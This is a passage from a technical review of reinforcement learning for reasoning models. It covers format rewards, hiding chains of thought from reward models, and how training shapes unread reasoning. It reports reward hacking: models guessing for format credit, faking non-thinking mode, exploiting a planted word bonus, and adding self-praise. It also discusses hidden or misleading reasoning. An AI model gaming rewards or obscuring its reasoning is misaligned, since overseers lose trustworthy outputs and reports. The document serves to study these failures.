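A model that already knows the format can still learn to skip the work if that is the easiest way to earn the reward. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames of the video. At each turn it writes a thought, then either requests frames from a chosen stretch, looks up the frame number for a timestamp, or gives its final answer. He and colleagues first taught it this syntax with 2,392 examples.

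When they added a format reward during reinforcement learning, the number of actions fell rapidly early in training. They attribute this to the size of the format reward, which was about as large as the accuracy reward. The model could reliably earn it by answering at once, even with a random guess, while each attempt to look at more of the video risked a format error and a reward of zero. This is the incentive to guess that would be expected from the arithmetic of large format rewards.

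He and colleagues removed the format reward. The model still had a reason to write valid actions, because a malformed action ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward, but it no longer earned a reward for a well-formed guess. The ablation plots the number of actions and gives no accuracy figures, so it shows that the format reward changed the model's behavior but not how much it lowered accuracy. Without the format reward, a version trained only on the Video-Holmes training set scored 56.1% on that benchmark, against 27.8% for the original model, but it also had extra training and other rewards. The final version, trained on a broader mix of data, scored 46.8%.

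The opposite incentive also caused problems. When the team rewarded the model for taking actions regardless of the outcome, it repeated the same action in a loop and its reasoning degenerated into meaningless text. Rewarding only correct final answers stopped this. But a reward that grew with every extra turn made training collapse, even when the team gave it only for correct answers. A format reward is safer in this respect because an output can earn it only once.

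*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for reasoning models, describes a model that earned format rewards while getting the problems wrong. The guide recommends rewarding the format only when the answer is correct. Its evidence is a case report without a controlled comparison.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested a much smaller payment for wrong answers. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and varied only the reward:

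- 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, and 0 otherwise;
- partial credit for the words that the answer shares with the reference;
- the same partial credit, but with 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with it.

They ran each version with three random seeds. The exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even when they measured exact matches. The gains came from partial credit for words. They also tested a version without the 0.1 reward for well-formed failures because, in an earlier pilot on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, that reward had seemed to obscure the signal about whether the model was using its search tool.

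The format reward suppressed useful behavior in *FrameThinker*, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that one encouraged useful behavior in a model that evaluates other models' answers. Without the format reward, this judge tended to skip its reasoning and became more susceptible to bias. Its agreement with the reference judgments fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, though it rose slightly on two other benchmarks.

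The two results are compatible because the formats required different things. The judge's format included written reasoning, so a judge that skipped it lost the reward, but the video model could satisfy its format without looking at any more of the video. A format reward keeps a model from skipping a step only if outputs without that step fail the format check.

### When a malformed output fails anyway

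Some developers have dropped the format reward and still got well-formed outputs. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, the predecessor of GRPO, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The share of outputs in the right format rose quickly. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME 2024 than a DeepSeek model trained from the same base, and it used a tenth as many training steps.

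The set-up made the format easy to learn. The prompt ended with an opening think tag, so the model did not have to produce one. The prompt also repeatedly instructed the model to put its answer between answer tags, which it usually did even before training. Hu and colleagues had removed the separate format reward, but the grader still read only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else received no accuracy reward.

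As described, the format reward did not check for a closing think tag. That tag matters most to a developer who wants to hide the reasoning from a reward model, unless the parser cuts the text at the opening answer tag instead.

*Video-ToC* (2026) compared training a video model with and without a format reward. Both versions used an accuracy reward that could fail to credit a correct answer outside the answer tags. The format reward was redundant, since both versions followed the format in 100% of test outputs and their accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of three benchmarks.

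Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *PrAg-PO*, using a grader that looked for a boxed answer and did not need the tags. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a mixture of prompts that asked for think and answer tags, a separate block for the model to check its work, or free-form reasoning. Each prompt had its own format reward. Without these rewards, the model largely ignored the requested formats and wrote free-form reasoning. It was also consistently less accurate, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With the rewards, the best results came after 2,480 and 2,720 steps.

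*Video-ToC* and *PrAg-PO* differ in many ways, but together they suggest that models keep the tags their accuracy reward depends on and drop the others. Lu and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain in *PrAg-PO* to the format rewards making the model practice several ways of writing out its reasoning, which reduced overfitting to one prompt. The gain is therefore not evidence for any particular layout.

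*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason in rounds. The model ends each round with a summary, and the next round starts from only the question and that summary. The reward depends on a correct final answer and on how few rounds the model needs, with no separate term for format. An invalid round ends the attempt, normally without a correct answer to reward, so the reward for correctness should already discourage format errors.

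In principle, a format reward adds little in a system like this. But Yan and colleagues taught the model the format from examples before reinforcement learning, and that step may have been essential. A model that rarely produced a valid round would almost never earn a reward, so it would have little to learn from.

*Atlas* (2026) trains a model to send parts of a problem to other models and tools. Removing the format reward lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to 53.3%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10 points, because the model made malformed tool calls. This happened even though a malformed call can spoil every later step, so the task reward should already discourage it. One possible explanation is that the task reward does not indicate why an attempt failed. If many attempts fail because the model chose the wrong tool or the problem was too hard, a malformed call gets the same task reward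 as those failures, while a format reward penalizes it separately.

Other 2026 ablations measured smaller effects. *ATLAS* (2026), an unrelated project on visual reasoning, found that answers became harder to parse without the format reward. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and reports larger losses on mathematics problems in eleven languages. The table gives accuracy, except for the judge, where it gives agreement.

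| Study | Benchmark | With format reward | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Video-ToC* | MMVU | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| *ATLAS* | BLINK | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| *Language as a Latent Variable*, 3B model | MGSM | 64.7% | 61.6% |
| *Language as a Latent Variable*, 7B model | MGSM | 75.9% | 71.7% |
| *Atlas* | Average | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | JudgeBench | 49.7% | 42.9% |
| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | RMB | 60.7% | 63.4% |

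A gap as small as the 1.3 points in *ATLAS* could come from chance differences between training runs. The larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance, and most of them favor the format reward. But these teams had built their methods around a format reward, and a team that found it useless would usually leave it out, as *Video-ToC* did.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model stop following a format that it mostly followed before training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the share of outputs with an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9% during GRPO training, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The drop in accuracy was almost entirely due to format failures, because answers in the required format were right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. Meanwhile, the average number of legal citations per output rose from 0.06 to 0.61.

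The paper treats this as reward hacking but does not establish whether the model was avoiding an answer or running out of tokens before giving one. Either way, the model lost the answer format even though it could not be correct without giving an answer. Jayadas and colleagues describe a similar collapse in earlier work on research agents, which stopped giving final answers when they got partial credit for matching words. Their own 0.8-billion-parameter model was trained with almost the same reward, with no format term, and did not collapse. They conclude that nobody yet knows what predicts this failure.

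### Training on format without correct answers

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, removed the accuracy reward and kept the format reward, so their rewards did not use the correct answers. The format reward depended on whether a program could read the final answer as valid mathematics, not on think tags. One version gave 1 for a readable answer and 0 otherwise. Another added a length reward that rose up to half the maximum length and then fell, and only readable answers could earn a positive length reward.

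They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set with each reward, and compared the results with ordinary training on correctness:

| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7% | 50.8% | 42.2% |
| Correctness | 26.7% | 73.0% | 56.6% |
| Format only | 26.7% | 72.8% | 53.0% |
| Format and length | 40.0% | 73.0% | 54.2% |

The most striking result, 40.0% on AIME 2024, comes from only 30 questions, which the model answered once each. Training on format and length got 12 of them right, and correctness training got 8. The two methods tied on the 500 questions of MATH-500, and correctness training did better on AMC. With a different training set, training on format and length reached 33.3% on AIME. There is stronger evidence that a reward can produce most of the improvement of a correctness reward without ever checking the answer.

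Much of this improvement probably came from stating answers in a readable form. In a separate test on MATH-500, format-only training raised the share of readable answers from 87.3% to 96.3%, and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. These gains are nearly the same size, as one would expect if the model had often solved problems but failed to state the answers readably. Training on correctness raised the share of readable answers almost as much, to 95.0%, without any format reward. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since the format-only model kept pace with the correctness-trained one for about 15 steps, made most of its gains in that period, and then barely improved.

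Xin and colleagues also gave each model 64 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On AIME, the original model solved 63.3% of the questions, the format-and-length model 66.7% and the correctness-trained model 73.3%. On the other two benchmarks, the trained models scored within about two points of the original. So the original model could already solve nearly everything that the format-and-length model could, but less reliably.

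From this, Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates abilities a model already has. That conclusion fits their format-and-length results, but it doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on correctness alone and found it stayed at least 13 points ahead of its base model even with up to 128 attempts per question. If training had only made the model more reliable, the gap should have shrunk with more attempts.

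The length reward changed how the model reasoned. Responses grew longer again after an initial drop, and words such as "wait" and "check" became more common, especially on hard problems. Accuracy also rose on AIME 2025, from 3.3% to 23.3%, compared with 16.7% after correctness training. AIME 2025 appeared after the model's release, so memorized test questions can't explain all of the gain. But the length reward is easy to exploit, and Xin and colleagues saw some outputs repeat phrases or keep switching approach without reaching a solution. When they tried an existing reward that simply rose with length, more than half of the outputs were hitting the length limit by step 54.

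Format-only training helped less when the base model was weaker. The average score of a model based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 18.7% to 30.4% with format-only training, but to 38.7% with correctness training. On AIME, it stayed at 3.3% with format-only training and reached 16.7% with correctness training.

A gain from a very low starting score can be misleading. In Xin and colleagues' tests, format-only training raised the DeepSeek-Math-7B base model from 1.0% to 27.4% on MATH-500. Zeng and colleagues, with a different prompt and set-up, measured the same base model at 19.4% before any training. Much of the improvement may therefore have been ability that the first prompt did not bring out. Zeng and colleagues' correctness-only training raised the model to 39.6%.

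## How and why is the chain of thought kept from the reward model?

A program that checks a boxed answer can ignore the text around it, but a reward model scores whatever text it receives. Developers who use a reward model to train a model to write letters or give advice therefore have to decide whether to include the chain of thought in that text, and many leave it out.

### From output to score

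After the parser separates z from y, the training program joins y to the prompt x, sends the pair to the grader and applies the score to the whole output. NVIDIA followed these steps in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models.

Suppose a user wants a short note apologizing to a neighbor for a noisy party. In one output, the model drafts a stiff note in its chain of thought, identifies that the apology is missing, and redrafts it. In another, the chain of thought digresses into planning a party. If both outputs end with the same note, they get the same score. But if redrafting usually leads to better notes, outputs with redrafting will score higher on average, and training will make redrafting more common.

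Bhaskar and colleagues call their version Reinforcement Learning with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT). In symbols, its goal of maximizing the average reward is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(y,x)$$

where π_θ is the model with weights θ, and 𝔼 is an average. Training with a reward model but without thinking has the same objective, except that there is no z to sample. One can also work out what a particular chain of thought is worth:

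$$V(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\; r(y,x)$$

V is the average score of the responses that the model would write after z. The chain of thought affects V only through those responses, so mistakes in it don't lower V if the model reliably recovers from them. In practice, the model usually writes only one response after each chain of thought. The score of that response is a noisy estimate of V, so good reasoning gets a low score when the response happens to be poor.

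### When the boundary is missing

Sometimes the parser can't find the boundary between the reasoning and the answer, because the model left out a tag or ran out of tokens while still reasoning. The developer then needs a rule for scoring the output.

A common rule is to give it zero. The training runs in *RLAR* (2026), a paper on automatically choosing reward functions, did this whenever Qwen3-8B failed to enclose its reasoning in think tags. This encourages the model to close the block before it runs out of tokens, but only if zero is a bad score. Some reward models also give negative scores. The one that Zeng and colleagues used at Tencent ranges from −5 to 5. Suppose three well-formed answers to a hard request score −3, −2 and −1 on such a scale, and a malformed output gets zero. The malformed output then has the best reward in the group and an advantage of +1.34, so training would teach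 the model to break the format on requests it handles badly. (The Tencent team avoided this by adding a format reward to the score instead of replacing the score with zero.)

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a safer rule. Two players argue in front of a judge model, which votes eight times. Each player's reward is its share of the votes, from 0 to 1. Neither the judge nor the opponent sees a player's reasoning. If a player fails to produce a valid thinking format, it receives −1 in place of its total reward, which is worse than losing every vote.

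Replacing the reward with −1 after a format error protects the mask better than subtracting a fixed amount would. Suppose a format error let the judge read the player's reasoning and subtracted only 0.3 from the reward. If seeing the reasoning raised the player's share of the votes from 0.4 to 0.8, the player would get 0.5 by breaking the format and 0.4 by keeping it. With a flat −1, a player can't gain this way, however persuasive its reasoning is. Like other strict penalties, the flat −1 is safest once format errors are rare.

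If the closing think tag is missing, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe sends the whole unfinished output to the reward model, which usually gives it a low score. NVIDIA limited outputs to about 12,000 tokens in this stage and kept the overlong ones in training, which pushed the model to finish in time. Judging from the rule, the drawback is that the reward model sees the chain of thought in these outputs. An unfinished chain of thought that reads like a polished answer should therefore score higher than a messy one. And if the model gives a good answer without closing the think block, the reward model might score it highly, which would teach the model that the tag is optional.

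Developers can also discard such outputs, as Zhao and colleagues did with those that hit the length limit. This exposes no reasoning and doesn't penalize long attempts at hard questions. But it also gives the model no incentive to finish, and if most failures are long, the model learns mainly from its short attempts.

Models that act over many turns need another rule, because one turn can be cut off in an attempt that later succeeds. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) replaced the advantage A of a turn cut off before its reasoning closed with min(A, 0) − 0.1. Such a turn gets −0.1 if the whole attempt had an advantage of +0.6, and −0.4 if the attempt had −0.3. This prevents a successful attempt from reinforcing its unfinished turns.

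An output with two closing tags raises a different problem, because parsers differ in which tag they cut at. The grader's parser may cut at the last tag while the program that displays responses to users cuts at the first. Users would then see the text between the tags, which no grader had scored, and training would put no direct pressure on its quality. Rejecting every output with more than one closing tag, as Mistral did for *Magistral*, avoids this mismatch.

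### Moving text across the boundary

When a reward treats the chain of thought and the final answer differently, a model can increase its reward by moving text from one to the other. Some of this is intended, since false starts belong in the chain of thought. But *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which moving text defeated the purpose of the reward.

Hybrid models can answer with or without thinking. To save tokens, developers often give a higher reward for a correct answer without thinking, and their programs count an output as non-thinking if it closes the think block immediately. Some models learned to close the block and then reason at length in the response. With a method called AutoThink, outputs labeled as non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, nearly as many as the 11,976 tokens of the thinking outputs. In one example, the model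 closed the block at once, reasoned with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", closed the block a second time and gave the right answer.

Gan and colleagues fixed this by capping the length of non-thinking outputs separately for each question. They set the cap at twice the average length of the text after the think block in the model's thinking outputs. That text normally contains only the solution. A correct non-thinking answer within the cap earned 2 points, a correct thinking answer earned 1, and any non-thinking output over the cap received −2. On every benchmark, fewer than 10% of the remaining non-thinking outputs showed the problem.

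A correctness reward can lead a model to reason in its response even without a bonus for skipping the think block. Zhu and colleagues, whose models had to answer after an empty think block, traced this effect to the training signal. Among responses to the same question, those the update favored looked more like the model's thinking-mode output than those it suppressed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a countermeasure. On tasks where words such as "wait" and "hmm" don't belong, the developers reduced the reward for correct responses that contained them, using three sizes of reduction depending on how many appeared. A model could presumably get around this by reasoning in the response without the listed words.

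Under CoT masking, the reward model's biases also affect how the output is split between reasoning and answer. In the Tencent team's runs, the answers grew longer than the reasoning because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. The team penalized answers that were more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, with the maximum penalty at a difference of 2,048 tokens. A model can avoid this penalty by shortening the answer or by padding the reasoning. The team added a second penalty, based on the length of the answer alone, but when it trained a model only on open-ended tasks, both the reasoning and the answers grew abnormally fast after about 50 steps. The team considered this reward hacking and stopped the run at around 150 steps. Mixing in mathematics and science questions made the growth much steadier.

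In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reward model judged only the final answer, but outputs quickly grew longer during training, mostly because of the reasoning. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking, since the reward model never saw the extra text. Longer reasoning probably improved the answer slightly in some cases and was never penalized. NVIDIA then compared the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately within each group and rewarded outputs for being shorter than the others. This made outputs about 30% less verbose without lowering accuracy.

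Length rewards can also shorten reasoning too much. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) hid the reasoning from the judge and tested three ways to control its length. Rewarding the shortest chain of thought made the model stop reasoning altogether. A two-sided reward that pulled the length toward a target cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The paper adopted the third method, a one-sided penalty, which preserved the quality of the answers. NVIDIA also gave a bonus for brevity, but according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reuses the recipe, an output had to be good enough to earn it. That condition may explain why NVIDIA's model kept reasoning.

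A format check can also set a minimum length for the reasoning. The format reward in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* requires at least 100 characters, which stops the model from skipping to the answer after a few words, although filler would also pass.

### Thought Preference Optimization

Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University described an early version of CoT masking in *Thinking LLMs* (2024). They wanted a model to think before answering any kind of request, including creative ones, but had no examples of good thinking to train it on. Their method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), starts from an ordinary chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A prompt tells the model to write its thoughts and then its response, separated by a fixed phrase or marker that a program can find by text matching. One version of the prompt doesn't specify what the thoughts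 should contain, and the other asks for a draft response and an evaluation of it.

For each instruction, the model writes eight outputs. A judge scores the eight responses without seeing the thoughts. The program then picks the outputs with the best and the worst response and keeps the thoughts attached:

$$(z^{c}, y^{c}) \succ (z^{r}, y^{r})$$

The superscript c marks the chosen output and r the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the whole chosen output more likely relative to the whole rejected one. The judge compares only the responses, y^c and y^r, but the update also makes the chain of thought z^c more likely relative to z^r. The researchers ran up to four rounds of this training, with 5,000 new instructions in each.

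The method also needed a format penalty. Without one, the share of outputs that the program couldn't split into thoughts and response fluctuated and was sometimes hard to control, so the researchers added such outputs to the training pairs as rejected examples, usually no more than 10% of them in a round.

Before training, prompting the model to write thoughts lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model, from 24.9% when it answered directly to 17.3%. After training, the thinking model won 52.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a model that had the same training without thoughts. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder requests, the trained model won 37.3% with thoughts and 33.0% without them.

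The AlpacaEval comparison uses each model's best round. After one round, the thinking model was behind, at 31.0% against 37.6%. It led by 7.3 points after the third round but by only 2.4 after the fourth, so the size of the advantage depends on when training stops. The gains extended beyond reasoning tasks to categories such as marketing, health and translation.

The models were worse at mathematics after training. The original model solved 69.7% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K when told to give only the answer. The model trained without thoughts solved 51.3%, and the thinking models solved fewer still. The researchers blame the set-up, since only 2.2% of their training instructions involved mathematics. The thoughts also became shorter over the four rounds, by 61% with the open prompt and 30% with the draft-and-evaluate prompt, although the researchers never directly rewarded short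 thoughts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and RLMT

DeepSeek used the same kind of mask on a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, showing the helpfulness reward model only the final summary makes the reward reflect how useful the response is to the user and minimizes interference with the reasoning. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

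So masking doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the model can still learn to write responses that the reward model overrates. The score applies to the whole output, so training also reinforces the reasoning that led to those responses. This may be why even a skill as distant as programming got worse.

RLMT provides the broadest comparison between thinking and non-thinking models. Bhaskar and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on about 7,500 real user requests. For most runs, they first used about 6,000 examples to teach the model to think. Each thinking model had a counterpart that was trained the same way but without thinking. The table gives the models' average scores on three chat benchmarks after training with GRPO, and the thinking models' lead before reinforcement learning.

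| Starting model | Thinking's lead before | Without thinking, after | With thinking, after | Thinking's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | 32.1 | 35.4 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.9 | 35.8 | 44.0 | +8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +4.0 | 31.8 | 39.2 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples first | −0.3 | 9.8 | 15.6 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples first | −1.0 | 23.5 | 29.0 | +5.5 |

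The thinking models finished ahead in all six cases. In the first two, their lead was larger before reinforcement learning began, so the examples account for it. In the other four, the lead grew during reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning is clearest in the two runs without examples, where the thinking models started slightly worse and ended more than 5 points better.

The advantage was mostly limited to chat. Thinking lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a general knowledge test from 72.8% to 67.3%, and the thinking models were not consistently better at mathematics. Bhaskar and colleagues also planted a flaw in the reward, and the thinking models exploited it sooner than the non-thinking models did. Because language models judged the chat benchmarks, the researchers also ranked responses to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred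 the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B to its non-thinking counterpart on 31 of the 50 requests (62%), which could be chance.

The quality of the reward model mattered more than thinking. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model that TPO had also used, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.8 with thinking and 8.8 without. With a newer reward model, it scored 39.0 with thinking and 33.1 without. Thinking added about 6 points in both cases, while the better reward model added more than 24.

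TPO and RLMT both compare a model whose reasoning the grader can't see with a model that has no separate reasoning, so neither isolates the effect of hiding the reasoning. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train two thinking models and let the grader read the reasoning of only one.

### Four reasons for the mask

The most practical reason is that reward models learn from responses. The TPO researchers had no judge that could evaluate thoughts and expected one to be hard to build, because people's thoughts are difficult to collect and might not help a language model. This reason is weaker now than it was in 2024, because developers have ways to grade reasoning. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward model that scores only the reasoning and reached 88.6% accuracy on held-out data. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference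 Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt telling a judge to grade the reasoning and ignore the final answer. But accuracy on held-out data doesn't show that a grader will remain reliable once a model is trained against it.

A second reason is that users receive the response, so the TPO researchers argued that it may be better to optimize that than a substitute, such as how good the thoughts look. Mehta and Chen took the same approach with tasks such as operating a simulated company's software, where their judges read only the final answer or the final state of the system, not the reasoning. For one of the five datasets, they also told the judge not to accept a response's own claims to have met the requirements. A chain of thought often contains such claims, so hiding it removes one way to mislead the judge. The argument for judging only the response is weaker when the reasoning itself might do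 harm, and DeepSeek's safety reward model does read the reasoning.

Masking also leaves the model free to explore. A reward model that prefers polished writing might mark down "60 + 42 = 112. Wait, that should be 102", even though the reasoning is there to catch such mistakes. Many models used as judges also favor long texts. To limit this bias when evaluating R1 on chat benchmarks, DeepSeek showed the outside judge only the final summary. A reward model with the same bias that could read the reasoning would give higher scores to longer reasoning whether or not it helped.

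The last reason is that reasoning may stay more informative if nobody grades it. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks careful or harmless, a model can score higher by making its reasoning look that way without changing its behavior. The reasoning could then mislead someone who reads it to find out why the model acted as it did. The TPO researchers and DeepSeek did not give this as a reason for their masks, although both valued being able to inspect the reasoning.

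## What does training still do to reasoning that no grader reads?

Training still shapes a chain of thought that is hidden from the reward model, because the score applies to the whole output, including the reasoning. A short derivation shows what the mask removes and what it leaves in place.

### The gradient of a masked reward

Training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise the average reward. For one prompt x, that average is

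$$J(\theta) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\; r(y,x)$$

The sum runs over every chain of thought z that the model might write and every response y that might follow it, and each pair counts in proportion to its probability. Training follows the gradient of J, which is the direction in weight space that raises J fastest. The grader stays fixed, so only the two probabilities depend on θ. For any probability π, the gradient ∇π equals π ∇log π, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. This gives

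$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\Big[\, r(y,x)\,\big(\nabla\log \pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The term with π(z | x) changes how likely the reasoning is, and the term with π(y | x, z) changes how likely the response is given that reasoning. The same reward r multiplies both terms. Masking removes z from the input to r but leaves both terms in place.

Averaging over the responses turns the reasoning term into

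$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\, V(x,z)\,\nabla\log \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

where V(x, z) is again the average score of the responses that the model would write after z. The probabilities of all chains of thought add up to 1, so ∇log π(z | x) averages to zero, and one can subtract J from V without changing the result. (GRPO estimates J with the group's mean reward.) On average, then, training favors a chain of thought if V(x, z) is above J and disfavors it if V(x, z) is below. Two chains of thought with the same V get the same weight, however different they look to a reader.

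Suppose the model redrafts the note apologizing for a noisy party in its chain of thought with probability p. Responses score 0.9 on average with redrafting and 0.6 without it, so the average score is J = 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p). If a single weight θ controls p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient of J with respect to θ is 0.3 × p(1 − p), which is 0.075 when p is one half. Training therefore makes redrafting more common, although the grader never receives the drafts. If responses averaged 0.9 either way, the gradient would be zero and training would not systematically change p.

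Loss masking of z would delete the reasoning term and leave only

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\, r(y,x)\,\nabla\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

In the example, the push toward redrafting would fall from 0.075 to zero if the chain of thought were left out of training. That would be a serious loss for a model meant to reason, so developers who hide the chain of thought from the grader still train on it.

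Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that researchers have seen rewards on outputs change the chain of thought.

### Accuracy, legibility and completeness

Readers want a chain of thought to be accurate, legible and complete. When the chain of thought is hidden from the reward model, training encourages each of these qualities only as far as that quality improves the response.

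The slip in the working for 17 × 6 didn't lower the reward, because the model corrected it before answering. An uncorrected slip would have lowered it. Training therefore favors accuracy in the steps that the answer depends on, but not in remarks that the model goes on to ignore.

The reasoning only has to be legible to the model. The model could write the same working in private abbreviations, or switch languages halfway, and lose no reward if it could still use the text to reach 102.

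Completeness is the weakest of the three. If a model can multiply 17 by 6 without writing anything down, V is the same with or without the written steps, so the model can leave them out. It can also leave out its reasons. Suppose a model flatters the user because the reward model gives flattering responses high scores. The mask removes the incentive to hide this plan, since no grader reads the chain of thought, but the model has an incentive to write the plan down only if doing so leads to better-scoring flattery.

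Many developers also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty covers the tokens of z as well as those of y, so it directly favors reasoning in the starting model's style. It is usually weak; Bhaskar and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used a coefficient of 0.001.

Hanna and Corrado prove a related result about when reinforcement learning produces reasoning. In their model, a thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent, but it can change what the agent does next. A training step replaces an action with a thought only if the agent, as it currently behaves, would earn more reward after that thought. The starting model must therefore already be capable of some better behavior that a thought can trigger.

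They illustrate this with an agent in a corridor of ten positions, with a reward at the right end. The agent has two thought states: in the first it walks left, and in the second it walks right. After one round of training, the agent has learned to switch to the second state before walking to the reward. After four rounds, it walks straight to the reward if it starts nearby, but still thinks first if it starts far away. After ten, it no longer thinks, because it has learned to walk right in both states.

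Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible policy in their model never thinks. The proof relies on discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes. In the corridor, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so a thought that no longer changes the agent's behavior only lowers the reward. Basic GRPO has no such discount, since every token of an output gets the same advantage. A language model that no longer needs its reasoning might therefore keep writing text that looks like reasoning but doesn't affect the answer, until a length penalty or a token limit stops it.

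### A planted reward

Bhaskar and colleagues' runs show how much reinforcement learning can change a model's reasoning even when the reward model scores only the responses and so never rewards the reasoning directly. They compared their best model trained this way, a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same model before reinforcement learning, using GPT-4.1-mini to identify the traits that differed most between the two models' chains of thought. Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to plan in a straight line, from sections to subsections to a checklist. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints in the request first, grouped related ideas, and went back to revise earlier parts of its plan.

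Bhaskar and colleagues planted a flaw in the reward for thinking and non-thinking versions of Llama-3.1-8B by adding a bonus of 6.81 whenever the response contained the word "absolutely". The bonus was half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores. They then measured the share of outputs that contained the word.

| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
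| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models ended up using the word almost every time, but the thinking model got there about 30 steps sooner. This may be because its gradient has two terms that both raise the word's probability. One makes the word more likely in the response, and the other makes the model more likely to write reasoning that leads to it, such as a plan to sound emphatic. A non-thinking model has only the first term. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report what the chains of thought contained, so this explanation is a guess. They also tested only one word and report no repeat runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

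They also looked for exploits that nobody had planted, by comparing each model's responses before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Responses grew by about 170 words for both the thinking and the non-thinking model. The non-thinking model added 6.8 bullet points per response, and the thinking model added 3.1. The share of responses containing self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 22 percentage points for the thinking model and 11 for the non-thinking model. The share that ended by inviting the user to continue the conversation rose by 23 and 18 points, respectively.

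### When the answer stops depending on the reasoning

If V is the same for every chain of thought, the reasoning term of the gradient averages to zero. Training can then improve the answers while the reasoning drifts or becomes less informative. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by training small models with rewards that depended only on the final answer and tracking two properties of their reasoning.

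The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how far the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain of thought off after k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. If the full chain of thought has T tokens, then

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big)$$

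where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A model that is 95% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning, and stays 95% sure throughout, has a CIR of 0. If the probability stayed at 5% and jumped to 95% only at the very end, CIR would be about 0.7 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.5 with natural ones.

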